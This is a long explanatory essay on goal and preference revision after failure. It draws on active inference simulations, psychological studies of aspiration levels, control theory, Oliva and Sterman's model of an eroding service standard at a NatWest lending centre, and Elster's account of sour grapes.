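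Friston's reply explains why a human's expectations make a dark room a bad place to hide, but it takes those expectations as given. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), which calls the dark-room problem a misapprehension, says that the expectations that define surprise may be innate, like an aversion to dehydration, or "shaped by learning according to experience". If they can be learned, a person who finds the dark room surprising could either leave it or get used to it.

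Sun and Firestone raise this difficulty with the example of thirst. On the predictive account, a thirsty person predicts that they are drinking water, notices that they aren't, and drinks to make the prediction true. But they could also remove the prediction error by predicting that they won't drink. This is often easier than finding water, so it is unclear on this account why anyone drinks.

### Optimism and curiosity

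Two groups replied to Sun and Firestone in the same year. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, say that agents have optimistic predictions, for example that their blood sugar will be adequate even during a famine. Some of these predictions have high precision from birth, meaning the agent holds them confidently and contrary evidence changes them little. The agent acts to fulfil precise predictions about its own movements instead of revising them. It also has expectations about when to act on a prediction error and when to revise the prediction.

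They accept that a goal can turn into a mere belief. When a child who thinks she is brilliant at maths finds out that she isn't, she lowers her expectation. They describe this as a change from something like a goal to something like a belief, and they treat lowering the target in this way as a normal part of learning. They see no essential difference between goals and beliefs, only differences in how firmly the agent holds the prediction and how attainable it seems.

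Sun and Firestone's second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, objects that nobody can say which predictions are optimistic without knowing what the agent desires. A feast with friends would cheer most people but not an ascetic. The theory was supposed to do without desire, but "optimism" reintroduces it under another name. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) defends the theory but questions the word for a related reason: an agent that seeks out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" in expecting to sit in one.

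They also ask about predictions that people hope will turn out false. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions produced the actions that fulfil them, this person would drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, would encourage the drinking.

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues rely on the information term in expected free energy. To keep surprise low over the long term, an agent has to learn how the world works, so it will leave the dark room even though this increases surprise for a while. They point out that models built this way make testable predictions, for instance about eye movements. They concede that the approach may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry, and they call the free-energy principle a framework that can't itself be tested.

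Sun and Firestone reply that the length of the period is never specified. It could be a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, so the answer can be made to fit nearly any behaviour. They also mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, which can hardly improve the patient's later predictions.

I think curiosity has a more specific weakness in an agent that can revise its preferences, which is that it fades, as the simulations below illustrate. Once the agent knows a place well, it has little left to learn there, and the preferences it picked up while exploring determine what it does next.

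### Agents that learned to like holes and walls

Sajid, Ball and colleagues tested learned preferences in FrozenLake, a simple computer game. Their version had nine squares, one with a Frisbee and another with a hole. They first gave an agent fixed preferences that made the Frisbee about 3,000 times more probable than the hole. That agent averaged 99.9 out of 100 while the Frisbee stayed in one place. An agent with no preferences, and no way to learn any, reached the Frisbee about half the time.

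Sajid and colleagues then set every preference count to 1 and let the agent learn its preferences from experience. An agent that kept falling into the hole came to prefer holes, and one that kept finding the Frisbee came to prefer Frisbees. In another ten runs, the agent also had to learn how the lake worked, which gave it a reason to visit every square. It explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. They describe it as having learned that "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

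They don't regard this as a failure, because by their definition an active inference agent succeeds if it settles into a consistent way of behaving and maintains it. They also see a practical advantage, since designers often struggle to write a good reward function, and an agent that learns its preferences will at least prefer outcomes it can achieve. But they accept that this agent would not suit a designer who wanted the Frisbee.

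*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) tests a similar method, called Pepper, on a lake of 16 by 16 squares. The agent first learned a model of its world. The researchers then froze the model and let the agent update only its preferences after each of 50 episodes. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and varied how often the map changed.

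Agents that learned preferences over states of the world stayed in a small area when the map never changed, and they grew more confident in their preference for that area. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they again stopped exploring and headed for one of two preferred states, whatever the map looked like.

In a three-dimensional version, agents moved around a small room with coloured floor tiles and grey walls. They developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there. Staring at a grey wall is close to sitting in a real dark room, and the agents chose it even though their planning score rewarded information. The researchers attribute this to how fast the preferences built up, how few different states the room offered, and a model that already predicted the room well. In another test,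 agents that discarded some of their accumulated counts kept exploring.

All of these agents started with equal counts and acquired their targets from experience, so none had a designer's target to give up. The arithmetic of the cold room suggests that the same rule would gradually weaken a designer's target too, but these experiments didn't test that. Sajid and colleagues warn that a designer who leaves preferences to experience gives up control of the agent. They would not use Pepper in a self-driving car unless somebody supervised the learning until the preferences were precise.

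Newer work has not filled the gap. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) examines how the form of an agent's preferences affects its behaviour in a grid world, but leaves learned preferences to future work. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) comes closer, simulating agents that shift the weight of their preferences between bodily needs. On the original maps, shifting the weights helped agents survive where the standard agent struggled but harmed them where it was already coping, apparently because they committed too heavily to one need. Additional maps did not show the same pattern, so it may be an accident of the first set. The agents also visited fewer bodily states, so they learned less about the others. An agent with a moving target could have the same problem, because it would learn less about warmth the longer it stayed in the cold.

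### Does fixing some expectations help?

An engineer can easily prevent this by holding the counts at 9 and 1 whatever the agent observes. Cold then keeps its surprise of 2.30, and the agent keeps trying to warm the room. It can still learn that the heater is broken or that winters are long, because that knowledge goes into its forecast. This gives the agent an ordinary fixed set-point, which the engineer still has to choose correctly.

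It is harder to say what fixed expectations explain about people. Sun and Firestone consider the suggestion that "I drink water when I'm thirsty" is a prediction that evidence can't revise. They report Klein's objection that people revise it all the time, when the water is unsafe, when they are fasting for religious reasons, or when they go on hunger strike. One could add exceptions for these cases, but people have to learn the rules of a religious fast, and a prediction with enough exceptions only describes what people do without explaining it.

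They compare this with an old dispute about behaviourism. B. F. Skinner said that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, and Noam Chomsky answered that such an explanation would fit anything. "She left the dark room because she expected to leave" looks just as empty. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* (2013) comes close to this explanation when it claims that agents "expect to explore and would be surprised if they did not".

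Van de Cruys and colleagues think few goals are absolute, so they don't need predictions that nobody can revise. They think a hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have higher precision than the bodily ones. This handles Klein's cases, but it raises the same question about precision. If experience can also change an agent's precision and its expectations about when to act, then repeated failure could teach it to stop acting and revise its target.

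Keeping forecasts separate from preferences may stop an agent from lowering its target in response to disappointment. A person can then expect to drink too much, prefer not to, and ask friends for help. Likewise, the agent in the cold room can forecast cold without coming to want it. But a forecast and a preference that can disagree look very much like a belief and a desire, which Van de Cruys and colleagues hoped to merge. The more completely a theory merges them, the less it can explain why disappointment shouldn't simply lower the target.

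In the unpublished letter *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) adds that a theory can reproduce behaviour exactly and still be wrong about the mechanism. A fixed expectation of warmth and a desire for warmth might produce the same behaviour, so we can't tell which one someone has by watching them turn on a heater.

Van de Cruys and colleagues claim that their account is testable because, once someone specifies the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, it should predict when the organism will act and when it will revise. The account would then be more than a restatement, provided that researchers fix the precisions before they see the behaviour. In the cold room, agents with counts of 9 and 1 behave the same on the first day as agents with counts of 900 and 100. An experimenter who knew the counts could predict that, without heat, the first kind of agent would start to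 prefer the cold after 9 observations and the second only after 801.

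## Students and athletes who fall short of a goal

People who miss a target can try harder next time, lower the target or give it up. Psychologists have studied this choice since the 1930s, mostly by asking people to set their own goals, letting them succeed or fail, and then asking again. People can say what they are aiming for, which makes this method more informative than watching someone turn on a heater. But they may announce one goal and privately judge themselves by another.

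### The level of aspiration

In a typical early experiment, someone throws rings at a peg, learns their score, says what score they will try for next, and throws again. Psychologists call this target the person's level of aspiration. Lewin, Dembo, Festinger and Sears (1944) reviewed these experiments in *Level of Aspiration* and found that people usually raised their target after reaching it and lowered it after missing it.

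The review also offered a theory of how people choose. Each target has a value if the person succeeds and a cost if they fail, and the person weighs both by how likely they seem:

appeal = chance of success × value of success − chance of failure × cost of failure

Reaching an easy target brings little pleasure, and missing a nearly impossible one brings little shame, so people tend to choose something in between. Here is an example, with invented numbers, for someone who throws ten rings at a time and then has a bad round:

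| Target | Value of success | Cost of failure | Chance before | Appeal before | Chance after | Appeal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rings | 1 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 6 rings | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| 8 rings | 9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.80 |

The most appealing target is six rings before the bad round and four afterwards. The thrower now expects to do less well but values each score as before, so four rings would still bring a pleasure of only 1. The thrower is more like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent than their hedonistic one, which would look for a way to make four rings feel as good as eight.

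### A semester, a season and eight trials

Later studies mostly found the same pattern. In *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?*, Theobald, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 of them and concluded that people generally raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. But some of the best-known studies contain many exceptions.

Campion and Lord (1982) followed 188 students who set their own goals for five tests during one semester. Williams and Hollenbeck (1987) report in *Goal importance, self-focus and the goal setting process* that 36 percent of the students who missed a test goal raised the next one. Of those who missed their goal on the first test, 44 percent kept it the same. These percentages have different bases, so they can't be combined to work out how many students lowered their goals. Students often didn't lower a goal after one failure,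 but they became more likely to do so as their failures added up.

Donovan and Williams (2003), in *Missing the mark*, followed 100 university track and field athletes through an eight-week season. The athletes had goals for their competitions and for the whole season, and they were more likely to lower either kind when they had missed it by a lot. Whether they attributed the failure to a lasting cause also mattered. They lowered their goals more readily in the second half of the season, when they had less time left to improve through training.

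In *Goal regulation across time*, Ilies and Judge (2005) returned to the laboratory with two studies covering six samples of participants. Each participant did eight trials of a task. The studies used three types of task, and the feedback was sometimes real and sometimes invented by the researchers. People lowered their goals after negative feedback and raised them after positive feedback. They lowered them whether the goal was for their own score or for how they would do compared with others. After positive feedback, only those with a goal for their own score raised it significantly.

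### How closely goals follow results

Theobald and colleagues combined 29 correlations between how far people had missed or beaten a goal and how much they then changed it, and found an average of 0.51. The average was 0.54 for successes alone and 0.43 for failures alone, so people seem to match their goal changes a little less closely to the size of a failure than to the size of a success. This difference is based on only five correlations for success and seven for failure.

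These correlations don't measure how far the goals moved. If everyone who missed a target lowered it by a tenth of the shortfall, the correlation would be 1, even though the targets would barely have changed.

There is also a problem with the arithmetic, which Theobald and colleagues point out themselves. Let G be the old goal, P the performance and G′ the new goal. Most of the studies then compare two differences:

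result = P − G

revision = G′ − G

The old goal, G, appears in both differences. If G, P and G′ were three unrelated numbers with the same spread, the two differences would still have a correlation of 0.5, because half of the variation in each would come from G. That is close to 0.51. But real goals and scores are related. A student's second goal usually resembles the first, which changes how much the overlap adds to the correlation. The effect may still be real, but I wouldn't rely much on the size of the correlation.

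The direction of the effect is more certain. Theobald and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tolli and Schmidt (2008) manipulated the feedback on an anagram task, so that success and failure did not depend on the participant's goal. Positive feedback made people more confident and they raised their goals, while negative feedback had the opposite effect.

Less is known about who lowers a goal and who doesn't. In one set of experiments, people lowered important goals less, and some raised them after a failure. In another, people who failed lowered their goals a lot for anagrams but less for things they valued for their own sake, such as working out. Confident people lowered their goals less after failure in only two of the four studies that tested this, and commitment to the goal made no difference in the two studies that tested it. In one study, students from poorer backgrounds reported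 stronger intentions to lower their career goals after discouraging feedback. Several of these studies were small, and nearly all the research on goal revision used university students.

### Goals that set other goals

William Powers, and later Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, described a person as a hierarchy of feedback loops, in which a higher loop acts by determining the set-point of the loop below. This theory makes sense of the students who failed a test and then aimed higher, which would be odd if they cared only about the test goal.

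Suppose a student wants an average of 80 over five tests, each marked out of 100, so she aims for 80 on the first. She scores 70. To reach her average, she now needs 82.5 on each of the other four, so her higher-level goal, the average, raises her target for each test. If she keeps scoring 70, the mark she needs rises to 86.7, then to 95, and before the last test to 120. She can no longer average 80, so she has to lower her goal for the average.

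This is roughly what Campion and Lord's students did. A later analysis of the data suggested that those who raised their test goals were really trying to control their course grade. Students lowered their course goal too, but usually only after repeated failure.

The explanation is plausible, but Campion and Lord came up with it after seeing the results. Williams and Hollenbeck add that the students who left their first goal unchanged were perhaps not regulating either their test marks or their course grade very closely. If the theory can explain raising, lowering and keeping a goal in this way, it may be able to explain any result. Researchers can reduce this problem by finding out beforehand which goals people care about. Williams and Hollenbeck did this with department store salespeople, asking how important their sales goals were and measuring how much they tended to focus on themselves.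 Among 88 salespeople, the variables suggested by control theory explained an extra 8 percent of the variation in the goals they set and 6 percent of the variation in their performance, which gives the theory some support, but not much.

In the example of the five tests, missing the target on one test raises the target for the rest, because each mark counts towards a fixed total. Many goals have no such total. Theobald and colleagues give the example of someone learning French who plans to study 30 pairs of words a day and manages only 20. She doesn't have to make up the other ten. Lowering the target to 20 may keep her studying, which would serve her higher goal of learning French. Similarly, a runner with a sore knee might cut her weekly distance so that she can still race at the end of the season.

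A change to one goal can therefore be judged by the goal above it in the hierarchy. The runner can ask whether the new distance makes her more likely to race, rather than whether it looks good by the old standard or the new one. This works for every goal except the one at the top, which has no higher goal to judge it by.

### Why don't people just lower everything?

Locke (1991), in *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory*, argues that control theory is mistaken. If people mainly wanted to remove discrepancies, he says, the simplest way would be to set each goal at whatever they had just achieved, or, better still, to have no standards at all. But people usually set goals above their present performance, which creates a discrepancy, and they tend to set a harder goal after reaching one. Locke accepts that people have hierarchies of goals, but he says this doesn't explain why someone who wants to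 get rid of tension would have a higher goal in the first place.

Part of this objection depends on how the person evaluates future outcomes. A hedonistic agent would do what Locke describes, but a realistic one would gain nothing by it. So people who keep their standards may still be reducing errors.

Locke's other point is harder to answer. A realistic agent with a fixed target has no reason to raise it after a success, yet people often do. Control theorists have said that they never meant the thermostat comparison literally, and they could reply that these people have a higher goal of improving or of getting good at something. But then the higher goal explains most of the behavior, and the feedback loop doesn't explain where that goal came from.

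### Relief or a new forecast

A student or athlete who lowers a goal might be trying to escape the disappointment of missing it, or might have learned that it was too hard. Only in the first case would they be lowering the goal in order to shrink the gap between it and their performance.

Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. Theobald and colleagues found that self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do the task, was the clearest link between a result and the next goal. Failure lowers this belief, and the goal falls with it. The evidence on feelings is mixed. In Ilies and Judge's experiments, good feelings after success consistently helped explain why people raised their goals, but bad feelings after failure did not consistently explain why they lowered them. In another study, students who missed their goals felt more anger and less joy and pride, and then aimed higher.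 But Ilies, Judge and Wagner (2010) followed the exam goals of 493 university students and found that both self-efficacy and emotional reactions linked feedback to the next goal, so disappointment may have some effect.

Schmidt (2012), in *The Setting of Personal Goals as a Bayesian Calibration Process*, tested the idea that people's goals gradually become forecasts of their own performance. He gave 155 students a task in which they hired temporary workers and set themselves goals. In his model, people estimate how they will do next from their past performance and how much it varies, then move their goals towards that estimate. This model fitted the students' goals better than one based on traditional goal-setting theory. But a third model, in which goals grow at a constant rate, fitted best, which Schmidt had not expected.

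If goals do follow forecasts, people partly resemble the active inference agent that observed a cold room until it preferred the cold. But once that agent expected the cold, the cold hardly counted as an error, whereas the ring thrower can forecast four rings, aim for four and still wish they were good enough for eight.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to ask people both what they are aiming for and how satisfied they would be with each possible result. If a student lowers her goal from 80 to 70 but would be just as unhappy with 70 as before, she has changed her plan but kept her standard. Locke mentions a 1990 study that measured both. The satisfaction people expected from a range of results predicted their performance nearly as well as their stated goal did, although the two measures didn't seem completely interchangeable.

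### When giving up helps

Some goals can't be reached by trying harder. A person may want a career that an injury has ruled out, or a child they can no longer have. Lowering such a goal by a few points doesn't help, and the person may do better to drop it and find another.

Wrosch and colleagues (2003), in *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals*, used a short questionnaire to measure how easily people stop putting effort into an unattainable goal and let go of their commitment to it, and how readily they take up new goals. They gave it to students, to adults of different ages and to parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. People who let go more easily, or took up new goals more readily, generally reported better well-being.

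The benefit may not be large. In a later meta-analysis, Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath (2020) found that both abilities went with a better quality of life, but both correlations were below 0.2, so each ability accounted for less than 4 percent of the differences in quality of life between people. The correlation for letting go was the smaller of the two.

These correlations also don't show that giving up makes people feel better. Someone who is already happy, or has money and friends, may find it easier to let go of one goal and start on another. The questionnaire asks what people usually do, so it doesn't show whether they gave up a particular goal or whether that goal was out of reach. An experiment would be hard to arrange because researchers can't randomly assign people to abandon what they most want.

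A regulating agent that lowers a goal keeps the control loop and changes its set-point, while one that drops a goal disconnects the loop. A student who stops caring about her grade has no error to correct, whatever mark she gets. This could be a relief, but it frees her to do something useful only if she has another goal to pursue. That may be why finding new goals was more closely related to quality of life than letting go of old ones.

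### Why satisfaction is not a dial

Locke points out that a goal is also a standard of satisfaction, so a higher goal makes any given result less satisfying. Lowering the goal therefore seems like an easy way to be happy. A student upset about scoring 70 could decide that 70 is excellent.

Lowering a goal after falling short of it rarely works, partly because the person has other goals that depend on it. Locke gives the example of a student whose exam score earns a B when she needs an A in the course to keep her scholarship. She can tell herself that a B is fine, but she may still lose the scholarship, and she will be unhappy unless she can change her whole hierarchy of goals so that she no longer cares about the scholarship either.

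Carver and Scheier suggest another reason. They think feelings come from a second loop, which measures how fast a person is approaching a goal and compares this with the speed they expected. Faster progress than expected feels good, and slower progress feels bad. The expected speed can change, but usually gradually, after repeated success or failure. Locke disagrees about the second loop, because he thinks satisfaction depends on the gap between a person's goal and the result they have or expect. On either account, people don't become satisfied just by saying they are.

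Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that this lack of control might protect us. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he writes that if we could deliberately "seize control of our pleasure systems", we could enjoy the pleasure of success without achieving anything, and he thinks that would be the end of everything. He suggests that our poor insight into how our minds work helps prevent this. His suggestion is a conjecture, and drug use shows that the protection is far from complete. It also assumes that people would judge pleasure without achievement as a hedonistic agent does.

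Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The Pursuit of Happiness*, used simulations to explore what purpose dissatisfaction might serve. They trained some reinforcement learning agents on a reward that combined the task's own reward with how it compared to the agent's expectations and to an aspiration level. In many environments, these agents learned faster and collected more of the task's reward than agents trained on that reward alone. They were also less happy, in the sense that they received less of the combined reward.

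Suppose an agent can open either of two boxes, one paying 1 and the other 3. It starts by assuming that both are worth 0 and always opens the box that seems better. If it happens to open the poorer box first, it learns that this box is worth 1, which is better than 0, so it never tries the other. If the agent instead has an aspiration of 2 and feels only the difference between the payment and the aspiration, the poorer box feels like −1. That is worse than 0, so the agent tries the other box, gets +1 and stays there. With an aspiration of 4, it also finds the better box, but that box feels like −1 every time, so the agent is never satisfied even though it is doing as well as it can.

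Dubey and colleagues also found that comparisons could do harm if they went unchecked or if there were too many similar options. An agent that is disappointed with everything keeps looking when it would do better to settle. The simulations show that discontent could be useful to a learner that doesn't yet know what the world offers, but they don't prove that human discontent evolved for this reason.

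The benefit depends on the agent being unable to change its aspiration just to feel better. If the agent in the example could lower its aspiration from 2 to −10 after opening the poorer box, that box would feel like +11, and the agent would have no reason to open the other one.

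## A bank that came to expect less time per customer

An organisation's standard can fall without anyone deciding to lower it, whereas a student who lowers her goal from 80 to 70 usually knows she has done so. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, studied such a case at a London lending centre run by the British bank NatWest. They used weekly data from June 1994 to May 1995 to estimate how much time the staff thought each piece of business deserved, and how quickly that amount fell.

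The bank had begun moving office work out of its branches in 1990 to save money. *Tradeoffs in Responses to Work Pressure in the Service Industry* (Oliva, 2001), a less technical account of the study, describes the centre's work, which covered personal loans, credit cards and small business accounts for 20 branches in the West End. An "order" was a task such as answering a customer's request or following up a missed payment, and usually ended in a letter or a telephone call. The bank expected staff to finish every order within 24 hours of its arrival.

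### A standard that moves only downwards

The official time per order was 1.17 hours, or about 70 minutes. The lending officers had their own sense of how long an order should take, which Oliva and Sterman call the desired time per order. Nobody recorded this number, so Oliva and Sterman inferred it by building a simulation of the centre and finding the values that best reproduced its records. They estimated that the desired time was 1.08 hours at the start of the period, already about five minutes below the official time.

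In the simulation, the desired time follows the time that officers actually spend:

weekly change in desired time = (actual time − desired time) / adjustment time

When officers spend less time per customer than they think right, their standard falls toward the time they actually spend, with a time constant of about 19 weeks (95 percent confidence interval, 13 to 29). The standard covers about 63 percent of the distance in that time, because each week's step gets smaller as the gap shrinks.

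Suppose the actual time stays at 0.95 hours. The desired time starts 0.13 hours above it and falls by about 25 seconds (0.13 / 19 hours) in the first week. It is about 1.00 hours after 19 weeks and about 0.97 after 38. The 19-week figure would be 0.98 with the fastest adjustment in the confidence interval and 1.02 with the slowest.

When officers spend more time on an order than they think right, the estimated time for their standard to adjust upward is about 814,000 weeks. If their standard had fallen to 1.00 hours and they then spent the official 1.17 on every order for a year, it would rise by about four hundredths of a second. The simulation matched the records best when the standard never rose at all, so the estimate should not be read as a literal duration of 15,000 years. But if the officers seldom had time to exceed their standard, the year contained few chances to see it rise.

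The active inference agent in the cold room also changed its target just by recording what happened. It would have preferred warmth again after enough warm observations, but the officers' standard, according to these estimates, would not recover.

### How the shortage disappears

The desired time matters beyond the officers' own desks because it also determines how many staff the centre seems to need:

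required hours = orders × desired time per order

work pressure = (required hours − available hours) / available hours

Officers can respond to pressure by taking fewer breaks and working overtime, or by spending less time on each order. Oliva estimates that they responded to a 5 percent rise in pressure with 1.8 percent more effort and 3.2 percent less time per order. They said they cared a great deal about customer service, but 14 of the 15 interviewed admitted that they did less to document transactions and sell additional products when they were busy.

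Here is an example with invented staff and order numbers. The centre has 1,080 staff hours a week and receives 1,000 orders, so it can give each order 1.08 hours. Orders then rise to 1,100 a week and stay there, and the bank hires nobody. The standard falls with a time constant of 19 weeks, and officers handle the extra load through a mix of more effort and less time per order, in Oliva's proportions.

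| Weeks after the rise | Desired time (hours) | Actual time (hours) | Required staff hours | Apparent shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1,188 | 108 |
| 26 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1,125 | 45 |
| 52 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1,098 | 18 |
| 104 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1,083 | 3 |

The standard approaches 1,080 / 1,100, or 0.98 hours, the time existing staff can give each order without extra effort. At that point the actual and desired times are equal, so the standard stops changing. Work pressure is back to zero, and the officers can go home on time. But at the official 1.17 hours per order, the centre would need 1,287 staff hours, 207 more than it has.

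A manager who uses the eroded standard to plan hiring will see almost no shortage, even though the arithmetic is correct. In the example, the manager would calculate a need for 108 more hours in the first week, but only 18 a year later. This matters because hiring at the real centre was slow. Managers took about four months to adjust their estimate of the staff they needed, since they didn't want to react to every busy week, and hiring someone took another seven. After 11 months, only about a fifth of the original shortage in the example is still visible.

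Oliva's simulation of a 10 percent rise in orders includes hiring, but the standard time per order still falls. Five weeks after the rise, no extra staff have arrived and the standard is 2 percent lower. Officers handle the rest of the increase by putting in 3 percent more effort and spending 5 percent less time per order than the new standard.

### Busy weeks and quiet weeks

The standard can fall even without a permanent increase in orders. Suppose the centre has 1,080 staff hours a week and orders alternate between 950 and 1,050. On average, it has enough staff to give each order 1.08 hours. In busy weeks, officers have to spend less time on each order, and the standard drops a little. In quiet weeks they have time to spare, but the standard doesn't rise. It keeps falling until staff can meet it even in busy weeks, at 1,080 / 1,050, or about 1.03 hours per order.

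An average week of 1,000 orders now seems to need only 1,029 staff hours, so 51 hours look spare. If managers don't replace the next people who leave, busy weeks will overload the staff again and the standard will start falling again. Oliva describes a similar spiral. The managers mistook shorter service for higher productivity and lowered their estimate of the staff they needed, which eventually put more pressure on those who remained. In his simulations, the standard kept falling well after staffing matched demand.

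The managers' reading was plausible, because officers do become quicker with practice, and a record of hours per order looks the same whether they have learned to work faster or have started leaving things out. To tell the difference, the bank needed to know what customers were getting, but the centre had no measure of customer satisfaction that managers trusted. The interviews point to corner-cutting, but they don't show how much of the fall in hours per order it explains.

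### The cost in sales

The standard fell by about 4 percent, or roughly two and a half minutes per order, over the period with data. Based on regressions, Oliva reports that this cut expected sales by 50 percent. Such a small change could have so large an effect because selling additional products was one of the tasks officers said they dropped, and a sales conversation may take only a few minutes. He thinks the figure understates the damage, since hurried officers also made mistakes in documents that someone later had to correct.

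The sales estimate still deserves caution because it comes from one office over about a year, and other things could have reduced sales in the same months. Central processing did improve the quality of the bank's loans. One officer credited the bank's monitoring system for this, but said that customers who felt they had become a number were difficult to sell to.

An earlier case in insurance shows how such a cost can appear elsewhere in the accounts. *Developing Theory of Service Quality/Service Capacity Interaction* (Senge and Oliva, 1993) argues that insurers had spent too little on service capacity, so the quality of investigation and negotiation declined. Expenses fell, but settlement and litigation costs rose by more. Lower profits then led managers to control expenses even more tightly.

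### Remedies tried in the simulation

The bank had three ways to slow the erosion without letting orders pile up. It could hire sooner, persuade officers to rely more on overtime and less on shorter service, or have managers insist on a level of quality. None stopped the erosion alone, so Oliva recommended all three together.

Oliva thought that the centre could cut its 11-month hiring delay only by half, because it depended on a district personnel office. Training new staff faster made little difference, because on average only 6 percent of the employees were inexperienced. Forbidding officers to shorten service would have stopped the erosion by definition, but he considered this unrealistic because officers decide for themselves how to deal with each customer.

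The first two remedies reduce the downward pull on the standard but don't raise it. To raise it, managers had to press officers to give each customer more time than the officers thought necessary. This pressure resembles a penalty that ties a controller's target to a fixed value, except that managers have to keep applying it.

### Evidence from other workplaces

Oliva expects erosion mainly where staff can vary the service and the employer can't quickly add trained people. A fast-food restaurant has a standard procedure and short training, so its employees will tend to work harder before they cut corners. Nurses will also work harder first, because they have strict professional standards and sympathy for their patients. But if the pressure lasts, they will eventually spend less time on each patient. These examples are stylised, and he didn't estimate the effects for either group.

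Oliva (1996), in *Empirical Validation of a Dynamic Hypothesis*, traces the theory behind the bank study to earlier work with the Hanover Insurance Company, after which researchers recast it as a general theory of services. Because the theory came before the study, a good fit to the bank's records is stronger evidence than it would be for an explanation devised afterwards. However, Oliva had helped to develop the general theory, so the test was not independent. Oliva and Sterman have put their model and the historical data online, where other people can rerun the analysis and try a different explanation.

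Tucker and Berry Jaeker (2017) later used two years of data from 203 California hospitals to examine how workload affects how long patients stay. They report that stays get longer as a hospital fills up, then shorter when it is very full, as employees speed up. This supports the link from pressure to shorter service, but hospitals could shorten stays in a crisis without coming to regard the shorter stay as normal. Rosenzweig, Queenan and Kelley (2019) tested self-reinforcing loops in service quality with five years of data from 417 American hotels, a much broader sample than one lending centre.

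Bagodi and Mahanty (2021), in *Drifting the goals archetype*, modelled a case in the Indian motorcycle and scooter industry and found that managers did better in the long run if they took other corrective action instead of lowering their goals. That result comes from a simulation, so it depends on how the modellers connected goals to effort.

None of these is a direct replication of the bank study. To replicate it, someone would need to fit the same equation to weekly records from another office and see whether the standard again falls within months and fails to recover. Asking the staff every few weeks how long an order should take would help, because Oliva and Sterman had to infer the staff's standard.

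### Should a goal ever be absolute?

Donella Meadows, who wrote about feedback in social and environmental systems, called this pattern "drift to low performance". In a newspaper column, Meadows (1991) describes a car repair shop that was so good that it attracted more customers than it could handle. It hired mechanics in a hurry, trained them poorly, and got worse until the extra customers left. She had also let her own jogging target fall from six miles to four, then two, then none. Her remedy is to "hold goals absolute", regardless of current results.

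In her book *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows adds that people tend to remember their worst results and dismiss their best ones as flukes. They then lower their goals to match a performance worse than their real one. The bank's standard could keep falling without this bias, even if its records of the time spent were accurate. As a second remedy, Meadows suggests basing the goal on the best past results instead of the worst.

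Holding the time per order at 1.17 hours would have kept the shortage visible to the people who did the hiring. But the bank already treated its 24-hour deadline as close to absolute, which is partly why time per customer fell instead. An office that holds both goals fixed has to hire people, pay for overtime or turn work away. If it can't do any of these, one of the goals will slip, whatever its managers decide.

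The second remedy could have made matters worse. Managers who regarded shorter service as higher productivity would have picked the fastest week as the best and asked everyone to match it. Time per order measures effort, and Meadows warns against confusing effort with result. If better software lets an officer do the same job in 50 minutes, the official 70 should fall. It would make more sense for the bank to hold to a standard closer to the result, such as complete documents or customers who were satisfied with the answer they got.

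Meadows's book contains other goals that deserved to be lowered or abandoned, because treating them as absolute would do harm. Early family planning programmes in India set targets for the number of contraceptive devices implanted, and doctors met them by fitting devices without the women's approval. In an arms race, each country aims to have somewhat more weapons than its rival. One way out she recommends is for a country to reduce its own stock first.

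The bank's change looks like erosion rather than a sensible revision because so little information went into it. In Oliva and Sterman's equation, the desired time per order changes only in response to the time officers managed to give. The equation includes nothing about customers, so the standard would fall just as fast whether officers were skipping credit checks or small talk. NatWest may have had good reasons to settle for an hour per order, but the drift didn't depend on them. A runner with a sore knee, by contrast, can consider whether a shorter distance will help her to race.

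This test can be hard to apply from outside. Meadows's column begins with a proposal for national standards on when to close polluted American beaches, which she calls a classic case of drift because it would standardise the definition of pollution instead of cleaning the water. But she also reports that New York declared 311 closings in a year while Maryland declared none, because Maryland doesn't close beaches. As long as each state uses its own definition, nobody can tell from the closings whose water is dirtier or whether it is getting worse. A common definition might be the first step towards the absolute goal she wanted, if the states didn't make it loose enough for their dirtiest beaches to pass.

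## The fox and the grapes: when lowering a desire is reasonable

The bank's officers lowered their standard without deciding to. People can lose desires in the same way, and philosophers discuss this mostly through a fable. A hungry fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis and can't reach them. In the French poet La Fontaine's version, the fox says the grapes are too green and fit only for louts, and La Fontaine asks whether saying so wasn't better than complaining.

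The social theorist Jon Elster is less forgiving in *Sour Grapes* (1983), where he calls the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference. The fox's attitude changes because he believes he can't get the grapes, not because he has learned anything about them. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person sees that their options are limited and deliberately shapes their desires to fit. For example, a pianist who injures her hand might put her effort into teaching and work at enjoying it.

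### Behind the fox's back

The fox could stop minding in two ways. He could come to believe, wrongly, that the grapes are sour while still wanting sweet ones, which is like warming the thermostat's sensor. Or he could know that they are sweet and stop wanting them, which is like setting the thermostat to 12. Elster opens his chapter with the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's attitude would be good Buddhism if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

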